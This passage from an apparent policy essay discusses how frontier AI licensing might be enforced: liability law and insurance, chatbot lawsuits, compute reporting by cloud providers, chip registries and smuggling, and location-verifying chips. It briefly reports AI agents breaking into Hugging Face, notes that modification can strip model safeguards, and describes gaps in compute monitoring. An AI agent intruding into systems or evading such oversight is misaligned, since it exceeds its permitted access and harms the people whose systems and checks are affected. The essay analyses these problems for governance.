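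The 14-day limit appears to have held, but for most of its history it was easy to obey because, until the 2010s, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, reported growing embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopping because of the limit. The American team stopped although no federal law required it to, so agreement among scientists helped enforce the limit.

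In China, that agreement did not stop the biophysicist He Jiankui. In November 2018 it became public that he had edited the genes of human embryos to make them resistant to HIV and that twin girls had been born. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade implanting such embryos but carried no criminal penalty. He had recruited couples, used a forged ethics approval and arranged for other people to take blood tests in place of the fathers, whose HIV infection would have barred them from fertility treatment. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and some had objected, but none made the plans public.

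A journalist broke the news after finding documents in a public register of clinical trials, where He's team had recently listed the work. He expected to become famous, so he had prepared videos and was about to speak at a conference. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. China then made implanting edited embryos a crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years. By the time of the trial, a third edited child had been born.

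Enforcement in this case was quick and needed no new technology, but it came after the births. The case would count as a success in Becker's formula, because the authorities discovered, proved and punished the violation. In the example of the ten companies, it would count as a violation that nobody stopped in time.

Parts of the British system for licensing embryo research would suit frontier AI. Both fields depend on a few kinds of specialist and on supplies that a government can license, such as embryos from clinics or chips in data centres. Naming a person responsible for each model would make it harder for managers to blame one another. If AI researchers came to regard certain experiments as shameful, as most biologists regard He Jiankui's creation of gene-edited babies, more of them might refuse to take part.

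The incentives are much less favourable in AI. A biologist gains little from an experiment she can never publish, whereas an AI company can profit from a secret model by using it for its own research. Embryo researchers also know that their limit is exactly 14 days, but experts disagree about when a model starts to "greatly accelerate" research. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, and extending it would have required more embryos, parents and doctors, whereas someone who stole a forbidden model could copy it in an afternoon.

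## Liability for harm

The penalties described so far depend on a regulator or prosecutor bringing a case. People harmed by an AI model can also sue its developer for compensation, which gives developers a reason to be careful even where no licensing agency exists.

A regulator could fine Fennimore for skipping its weapons test even if the model never hurt anyone, while a victim could sue only after being hurt and would have to show that Fennimore caused the harm. But victims don't have to wait for an agency to act, and once they sue, the court can order Fennimore to hand over emails, test results and other internal documents. In the 1990s, Minnesota's lawsuit against the tobacco industry forced companies to produce about 35 million pages, including research on nicotine that they had kept from the public.

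### Lawsuits or rules in advance

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) sets out four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules that apply in advance: whether the company or the government knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

One argument for liability is that it leaves the choice of precautions to AI developers, who usually know more about their models than officials do. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so a court doesn't have to decide which precautions were worth their cost. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains that a regulator has to make that judgement when writing a safety rule. Developers have less of a knowledge advantage for some catastrophic risks, since governments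 hold secret information about biological weapons and could compare results from several developers.

The second consideration, ability to pay, favours rules set in advance, because a catastrophe could cost far more than a developer owns. A developer's chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. If a teenager dies after long conversations with a chatbot, his parents may find the conversations on his phone. A hospital shut down by hackers may never learn who they were, let alone which model they used.

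Liability costs little to administer when accidents are rare, because courts act only after somebody is hurt. Shavell (2012) adds that courts can therefore examine a company's behaviour in more detail than inspectors can. This cost advantage matters less for frontier AI, where inspectors would have only a handful of companies to check.

Liability therefore suits common, traceable injuries better than catastrophes, but a government can combine it with regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that the combination is generally best, because regulators know too little about risks and companies may avoid paying for harm.

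In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil would rely on liability more heavily than van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung do. They think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil's approach needs a way to handle companies that can't pay damages.

### The firm that cannot pay

Suppose Tarrant, a developer with $10 billion in assets, could spend $500 million on a precaution that removes a 1 per cent chance of its model causing $100 billion in harm. The precaution is worth taking, because it prevents an expected harm of

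0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

But Tarrant can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

Tarrant saves money by skipping the precaution, which would pay for itself only if Tarrant had more than $50 billion in assets. Google's parent company, which made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, could afford a very large award. A developer that investors value at $200 billion might not be able to, because much of that value is expected future profit, which a catastrophe could eliminate.

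Lawyers use the term "judgment-proof" for a company that can't pay the damages it owes. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the same problem in AI legal services, which often come from young companies with little money.

The problem can be smaller under negligence, where a company pays only if it took too little care. Suppose Tarrant has $30 billion, and the precaution reduces the risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Under strict liability, the precaution saves Tarrant 1 per cent of $30 billion, or $300 million, less than the precaution costs. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing, so the precaution saves Tarrant 2 per cent of $30 billion, or $600 million, and is worth taking. Shavell notes this advantage, but it depends on courts correctly judging how much care was reasonable.

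### Insurance, capital and punitive damages

A government could require Tarrant, with its original $10 billion, to buy insurance for the other $90 billion. An insurer that saw the precaution was missing would charge about $900 million more for the policy. Skipping the precaution would then cost Tarrant $1 billion, including the $100 million expected loss from its own assets, so Tarrant would take the precaution.

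This works only if the insurer can tell whether Tarrant took the precaution. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) shows that when insurers can't observe precautions, compulsory insurance can make companies less careful, because the policy covers losses they would have borne themselves and the premium leaves them with less to lose. An insurer would therefore need auditors and model tests, much as a licensing agency would.

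$90 billion of insurance would also be hard to find. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool, but together these provide only about $16 billion, and the law caps the operators' liability at that level.

Some insurers are reluctant to cover even ordinary AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from their policies. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI. Other insurers have begun selling policies specifically for AI, according to *Acting with AI* (2026). Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on the requests for exclusions and to require explicit AI cover when they buy from frontier developers.

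*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a narrow insurance requirement for catastrophic risks. A single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, would insure a few major companies. Developers could not satisfy the requirement with a "captive", an insurer owned by the company it insures. With only one insurer, they also could not shop around for a more lenient one. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced policies to win customers, and even encouraged clients to hide information.

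A minimum capital requirement would be easier to enforce, because a regulator could check it from a company's accounts. If developers had to hold at least $50 billion, Tarrant could not operate. But the rule would also exclude small companies whose models would do more good than harm, which is Shavell's main objection to such requirements. It would also leave frontier AI development to a few very rich companies.

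Weil's solution is to make companies pay more for smaller accidents. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to account for catastrophes that nobody could pay for. Suppose Tarrant's missing precaution also creates a 10 per cent chance of a smaller accident that causes $30 million in harm. Because Tarrant can't pay for the full catastrophe, $900 million of the expected harm goes unpunished. A court could make up for this by ordering punitive damages after the smaller accident of

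$900 million ÷ 0.1 = $9 billion

Tarrant could just about pay this, and the threat of having to would make the precaution worthwhile. But the award would be 300 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, also by Weil, accepts that current law greatly limits punitive damages and argues for changing it.

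A court would also have to estimate how likely a catastrophe had been. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, experts' estimates could have differed a hundredfold, and the damages would have differed just as much. If a dangerous failure hurts nobody, there may be no one who can sue.

Weil also concedes that developers might eliminate small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore base punitive damages heavily on how much preventing a given kind of accident also reduces the larger risk. That is sensible, but it requires the court to estimate another quantity that nobody can yet measure well. Weil's framework for a February 2026 talk, described by Harvard College (2026), added compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, so someone would still have to test the model.

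### What a victim has to prove

| Basis of the claim | What the victim must prove | Where technical evidence is hardest to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer took too little care, and this caused the harm | Whether a reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm |
| Strict liability | The developer's activity caused the harm | Which model caused the harm, and how much it contributed |
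| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | Whether a safer design was possible and would have prevented the harm |

Suppose a man with little scientific training poisons several people after consulting three companies' chatbots, including Fennimore's. His saved conversations show each chatbot's answers. An expert would still have to judge whether he needed Fennimore's answers to carry out the poisonings or could have learned as much from the other two chatbots or a textbook.

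If the victims claim negligence because Fennimore skipped its weapons test, they must also show that the test would have prevented the poisoning. Their experts could run the test now if Fennimore has kept the same version of the model. If the model passed, this part of the claim would probably fail, even if the managers had behaved dishonestly.

Strict liability would make the skipped test irrelevant, but the victims would still have to prove that Fennimore's chatbot had contributed to the poisoning. American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares building frontier AI to blasting or keeping a tiger. Few companies build frontier models, but people use their products every day, so lawyers could argue either way about whether building them is uncommon. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict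 Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues that courts should drop that condition.

### Moving the burden of proof

A legislature can help victims by telling courts what to assume when evidence is missing. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence once the victim has presented a plausible claim. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their laws, and the directive covers products that go on sale after that date.

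The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that they are likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. In the poisoning case, the victims would need enough evidence to make Fennimore's contribution likely, and Fennimore would have to produce experts to refute it. If neither side could establish what happened, Fennimore would lose. This rule helps victims, but it may make a careful developer pay for harm it did not cause.

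The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have created similar presumptions for negligence claims, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Victims who claim negligence must therefore rely on national rules.

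Requiring companies to keep records can reduce the need for presumptions. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically, and their providers must keep the logs for at least six months. A similar rule for frontier models could require developers to keep conversation logs and a copy of each released version, although storing conversations for longer would put users' privacy at risk. The logs could show which model gave which answer, but experts might still disagree about whether the answer contributed to the harm.

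### The lawsuits so far

Most of the prominent lawsuits over harm from chatbots concern suicide, violence or delusions. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that makes role-playing chatbots, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including those for product liability. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

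At the end of that month, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI be coordinated, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). One concerns Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination lets the plaintiffs share the work of obtaining OpenAI's documents. None of these cases appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

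The companies dispute whether the law applies to them. Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports Google's argument that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability claims. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

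On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had made unfounded claims that its products were safe. Florida had brought a similar case in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state can often prove that a company misled consumers without proving that its product caused a particular death. The new complaints also cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa has made a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

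That claim is closer than the suicide cases to the dangers that frontier licences are meant to control. Victims in the suicide cases are identifiable and their conversations often survive, so even large awards would be weak evidence of whether liability can deter a catastrophe.

### Should an audited company be protected?

Some proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they met safety or disclosure standards. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence in injury cases if an approved private body had certified them. A federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 would protect developers from many claims over AI tools used by professionals, such as doctors, if the developers published technical documentation about their models.

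The economic case for protecting developers from liability is that courts make mistakes. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that unpredictable lawsuits discourage companies from doing things that benefit society more than they benefit the company. It suggests setting safety standards in advance, and that meeting them should sometimes block lawsuits entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty. Protection could also persuade developers to accept audits that no law requires.

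The argument against this protection is that it gives a developer little reason to do more than the standard requires. If the developer's staff found a danger that the auditors had missed, the developer could leave it unfixed and still avoid paying the victims. Victims would also lose the power to demand internal documents, which might have shown that the audit was poor.

American law protects the makers of some federally approved medical products from lawsuits more than others. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most claims under state law that its design was unsafe. A year later, the Court upheld an award to a musician who had lost an arm after an injection, even though the FDA had approved the drug's warning label. The difference came largely from the wording of the statutes, so Congress would have to decide whether an AI licence should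 block lawsuits.

Full protection from liability is hard to justify while AI audits can't reliably detect deception and model tests can miss dangerous abilities. A more limited rule could have courts presume that an audited developer was careful about the dangers the auditors examined. Victims could rebut this by showing that the tests were weak or that the company hid something from the auditors.

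## Finding developers who never apply for a licence

Auditors and inspectors can examine only companies they know about. If Fennimore trained its 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP model on chips rented under several names and never applied for a licence, an insider might report it. If nobody did, the regulator would have to look for traces the project left with other people. An AI project is much easier to hide than a drug trial because it mainly needs chips, electricity and a building.

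Some developers hide their projects, others work openly in countries where the regulator has no authority, and many people modify finished models they have downloaded.

### The falling cost of training

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that governments could not enforce an AI licence because malicious developers would ignore it. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) considers one remedy, making data centres report customers who use a great deal of computing. Kapoor and Narayanan thought this would work less well every year because, as training became cheaper, officials would have to watch smaller customers in more countries.

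Their main example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models. Its developer used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. They estimated that this cost less than $1 million, since Amazon's cloud prices for such a chip ranged from $1.44 to $4.10 an hour and bulk buyers usually pay less. They added that training an image classifier of a given quality became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 times cheaper each year. They wrote that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible but would at most "buy a few years of time".

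Falcon was well short of the frontier. Sam Altman said that GPT-4, the leading model of the time, cost more than $100 million to train. Falcon therefore showed that developers could train a good model cheaply, though training the best ones was still expensive.

The computing used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over a decade, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to published estimates.

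Fennimore's run shows how much depends on the true rate. Its 10,000 chips ran for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $43 million. If chip prices stay the same,

cost of an equally capable model after t years = $43 million ÷ (yearly reduction)^t

The cost takes almost three and a half years to fall to $1 million at the slow rate, and 11 months at the fast rate. On the same assumptions, a run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million. Some capable models have cost far less. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments.

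Closed models are now less than "a few years" ahead of models anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found a longer gap in hacking ability.

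This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that licensing would gain little time, though for a different reason from the one they stressed. The companies that have nearly caught up are easy to find. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, is a well-known company in Beijing, but an American regulator has no power to make it apply for a licence.

Kapoor and Narayanan also opposed licensing because it would put a few companies in control of AI and leave thousands of products with the flaws of one model. They preferred to let many universities, companies and nonprofits build and test advanced models in the open.

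### The case for gathering the chips

Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that training is getting cheaper but draws the opposite conclusion. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he argues that governments should prepare now to restrain AI, because they may soon be unable to.

His argument starts from the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. The weights of the leading downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer can't prove that it has deleted every copy. Governments would therefore have to prevent the training, which requires knowing where the chips are.

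Under Barnett's plan, governments would prohibit training above a set amount of compute and move every large group of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory and use monitoring hardware to confirm that nobody was running forbidden training. Rival countries would have to check one another's compliance. Governments would also restrict research into more efficient training, because each improvement would force them to lower the threshold and monitor smaller groups of chips. If a single consumer graphics card could ever train a dangerous model, control through chips would fail altogether.

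Barnett concedes that these measures are less useful to governments willing to accept considerably lower assurance. He writes that comprehensive monitoring of training may not be directly relevant to rules that rely mainly on liability or on companies' reports under their safety frameworks.

The disagreement is largely about how many hidden projects a country can tolerate. A regulator that finds nine out of ten has failed if one secret training run could lead to a catastrophe, but it has done fairly well if the purpose of a licence is to make the largest companies test their models before release. Even Barnett's plan relies partly on people, through compulsory reporting, protection for whistleblowers and possibly resident inspectors.

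The vast majority of AI computing power is currently in relatively few large data centres, which helps regulators find unlicensed developers. Barnett worries that the computing power elsewhere, though a small share of the total, may grow large enough in absolute terms for a dangerous training run.

### What cloud providers could report

Banks already help governments find people who want to stay hidden. Under anti-money-laundering rules, a bank must identify each customer and, if the customer is a company, the people who own or control it. It must also keep records and report suspicious transactions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim to give cloud providers similar duties when customers buy large amounts of computing power.

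Providers would not have to read a customer's data or code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), another survey, notes that for billing they already record the number and type of chips, the hours used and the power drawn. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, they would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold.

For Fennimore's chips, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 6.9 million chip-hours. If Fennimore bought its 21.6 million hours equally from four providers, each would sell it only 5.4 million, so no provider could tell from its own records that the threshold had been crossed. The law would have to make all of them report their large customers, and those customers' real owners, to a single office that could add up the figures. Ansari rates customer checks as straightforward for one provider but considers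 this kind of coordination difficult.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered US officials to require cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule. Ansari concludes from the order that such reporting is workable, but the order is weak evidence for that because the rule never took effect.

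The record of the banking rules is discouraging, because they seem to miss most criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized or froze less than 1 per cent of such money, probably about 0.2 per cent. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that between 2010 and 2014 European authorities froze 2.2 per cent of criminal proceeds and confiscated 1.1 per cent. These figures leave out any crime that the rules deterred, and nobody knows the true amount of criminal money.

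Reports from cloud providers would be easier to investigate than reports from banks because there would be far fewer of them. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 financial year, more than investigators could follow up. Few companies can supply thousands of advanced chips for months, and few of their customers want that much computing power. An office that received several hundred reports a year could telephone every customer reported.

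The providers' incentives are a harder problem, because a customer like Fennimore is worth $43 million to them. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to American money-laundering charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion. It had failed to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions over six years, and some of its employees had accepted gift cards from a man laundering money through its branches. A cloud provider would need to fear a similar penalty, and officials would need to inspect its checks on customers.

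### Purchases and power

A developer with its own data centre doesn't need a cloud provider, but it still has to buy chips. A registry could give each advanced chip a number and record its owners from the factory until its destruction. Ansari judges this possible in the near term. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips, and O'Gara and colleagues put high-end AI chips at less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced, so the registry would hardly affect makers or buyers of other chips. It would work best for new chips because, as Barnett points out, those already sold are harder to find, particularly if no formal record of them exists.

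The electricity company would also have a record of Fennimore's power use, since utilities already meter it. If each chip, with its share of the cooling, drew 1.4 kilowatts, the 10,000 chips would need 14 megawatts, about as much as 12,000 American homes. But the utility couldn't tell from the meter whether the chips were training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as weather modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

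Power records are more useful for choosing whom to question than for proving a violation. An official who finds an unexplained 14-megawatt building can ask who owns the chips, check the answer against the registry and send an inspector.

### Making unregistered models hard to sell

A different approach is to make a secret model less profitable. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) returns to a July 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly to make developers register their most advanced models before deploying them in a country. Developers would not have to pass any test, but they would have to tell the government, in confidence, how much computing and data they had used, which tests they had run and what they knew about each model's abilities and risks.

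Unusually, commercial customers would share the burden of enforcement. A business that bought an unregistered model, or a service that ran on one, would face a penalty, just as an employer does if it fails to check that a new worker has permission to work. Every commercial customer would have a reason to check that a model was registered, so the government would need fewer inspectors. A foreign developer would have to register to sell in the country, even if officials could not visit its offices.

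If the government suspended a registration, customers would have to stop using the model. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". This power to withdraw permission would also make the registry close to a licensing system. She suggests that software might check a model's status each time a customer used it, and acknowledges that engineers would still have to design this.

China has shown that a registry can work through intermediaries. It requires companies to register many public chatbots. In August 2023, shortly before new rules took effect, Apple removed many ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese app store. In the United States, New York's disclosure statement comes closest to Hadfield's idea, but it puts no duty on customers.

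Customer checks do little about a model that nobody sells. A developer could use an unregistered model for its own research or trading, and a criminal would be willing to use one. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check a model that it downloads and runs itself. The proposal therefore works better against ordinary commercial developers, including foreign ones, than against the secret projects that worry Barnett.

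### Chip exports as a test of paperwork

At least one government has tried to control AI through paperwork on a large scale. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. Exporters shipping the chips elsewhere rely heavily on buyers to declare who will use them and where. American officials can visit the declared site, but very few have been stationed abroad to do this. In 2025 one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

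Many chips have reached China anyway. Grunewald and Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips there in 2024, with 140,000 the most likely number. That many would be enough for 14 projects as large as Fennimore's, though the chips went to many different owners. *Tracking AI Chips*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in September 2026, called the diversion "indisputable" but its exact volume unknown.

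In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion in technology to China. One of them, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Four other cases involve about $974 million in chips and servers and 11 defendants, two of whom have pleaded guilty. Prosecutors say the paperwork in those cases named buyers who never took delivery, according to Faisal's *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (2026).

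Other countries have helped. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior manager at Nvidia, in a case involving 130 advanced servers. It was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

The American cases add up to about $3.5 billion over roughly three years. The 140,000 chips that Grunewald and Fist estimated for 2024 alone would be worth $4.2 billion at $30,000 each. The comparison is crude, because the cases include whole servers and the estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that prosecutors have found only part of the trade. The Super Micro charges also came late, more than two years after the scheme allegedly began in October 2023.

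Investigations can be slower still. In 2024, American officials began examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China. No charges were public by December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The suspicion may prove unfounded.

Some doubtful transfers may not break the rules. CBS News found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips, and that some had leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns*, 2026). In November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole in the controls (Dille, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026). The department has also said that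 shipments of advanced chips to five countries will need licences, except for those to businesses headquartered in the United States (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026).

A domestic licensing agency would probably do better than export controls have. A smuggler has to hide a crate only until it crosses a border, after which American investigators can't easily follow it. Fennimore would have to hide thousands of chips while they ran together for months, in a country where officials can get a search warrant. The record of export controls is a better guide to projects abroad, and it shows that declarations are of little use unless somebody checks them.

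### Chips that report where they are

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for verifying their location. The mechanism could be an inspection, a statement by the company or a signal from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Inspections and statements are ordinary institutional methods, so the bill would not necessarily lead to new hardware.

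The signal would work by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed. Because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond,

greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip declared to be in Singapore replies to a server there in 2 milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of that server. A 40-millisecond reply would prove only that the chip was within 6,000 kilometres, so somebody would have to investigate. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

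CSET expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It considers signals from the chip, backed by physical inspections, the best available method and thinks they would give investigators useful leads. But it warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends first letting companies try several approaches, then making one body responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, even when the chip changes hands.

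The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

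In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other export measures to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the move as an escalation of the rivalry with China. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance, but as of 5 December they are not law.

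Even if the bills pass, chips will not start reporting their location immediately. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who writes as a non-lawyer, also objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced.

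Knowing where chips are located would help a licensing agency find a large group of undeclared chips, but it would not show what the chips were computing.

### Which monitoring methods exist

Ansari's hardware survey, published in April 2026, rates 20 methods by how close they are to use. The main ones are:

| Readiness | Methods | What they could tell or do |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, power meters, analysis of trade data, inspections of data centres | Show who has many chips and roughly how hard they are working |
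| Deployable now with a co-operative cloud provider | Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Separate training from other computing |
| Needs engineering but no new science | Location checks by software, a chip registry | Show where chips are and who owns them |
| Needs research | Meters inside chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, chips that stop working without a valid licence | Measure training compute or prevent unlicensed use |
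| Idea only | Training runs that start only when several governments approve them electronically | Give countries joint control |

The top rating covers working prototypes as well as systems in daily use. For instance, software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but no one has systematically tested it on customers who don't want to be identified.

Parts of the less mature methods already exist. Nvidia's H100 chip counts the operations it performs, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, not to provide evidence for a regulator. The chip also has a secure area that can prove some facts about its own work. According to Ansari, this does not yet cover large groups of chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against tampering and the privacy of chip owners among the unsolved problems.

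A full metering system inside chips would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to spread widely enough. If a company had started when the survey appeared, the meters would become common sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Even at the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, the cost of matching Fennimore's model would have fallen from $43 million to roughly $100,000 by late 2031. The meters could still measure the largest runs of the 2030s, but they would arrive too late to stop today's frontier abilities from spreading.

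The methods available now depend mostly on institutions. A company has to keep the billing records, a utility has to read the meter, and an official needs the right to see both. These methods could probably find a project of Fennimore's size in a country with a competent regulator, but they are much less useful for finding a project a hundred times smaller.

### Models that anyone can download

People who modify downloadable models need even less computing power, because they start from weights that somebody else has trained. Adjusting those weights can take a few chips for a few days. Such a job would look ordinary to a cloud provider, and someone who owned the chips would not need a provider. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari bases his ratings on large commercial providers and treats models that people run on their own machines as a gap in coverage. Modification can also remove safeguards inside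 a model, although a company that hosts the model can still apply its own.

The EU has decided not to pursue most of these people. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Fennimore's model, that would be about 10^25 FLOP, or $14 million at $2 a chip-hour. The rule exempts thousands of small developers and researchers, but a modification can make a model more dangerous with far less compute than that.

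A licensing agency's best opportunity to act comes before the developer publishes the weights. It could require separate permission to publish them, with stricter tests than for a model that stays on the company's own computers. Suspending a licence is one of the strongest penalties against a company like Fennimore, but it does little once people have their own copies. Officials could still order websites to remove the files and forbid businesses to use them, as under Hadfield's registry, but this would reduce ordinary use more than deliberate misuse.

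Hadfield thought downloadable models were too small to count as frontier models, but the gap of about three months means a registry could not leave them out for long. The best of them also comes from China. An American agency could stop an American company from publishing a model, but it would need China's agreement to stop Moonshot from publishing an equally capable one. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely today to accept the inspections such an agreement would require, but that they might if they came to see inspections as the only way to avoid a catastrophic race.

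## Measuring what licensed models can do

Auditors can confirm from Fennimore's records that staff ran the weapons test on the released version, that the model scored below the limit, and that the head of safety signed the result. But the records can't show whether a dangerous model would have failed the same test, so someone has to test the model another way.

Regulators of cars and banks have faced the same difficulty, with very different results.

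### Volkswagen's diesel cars

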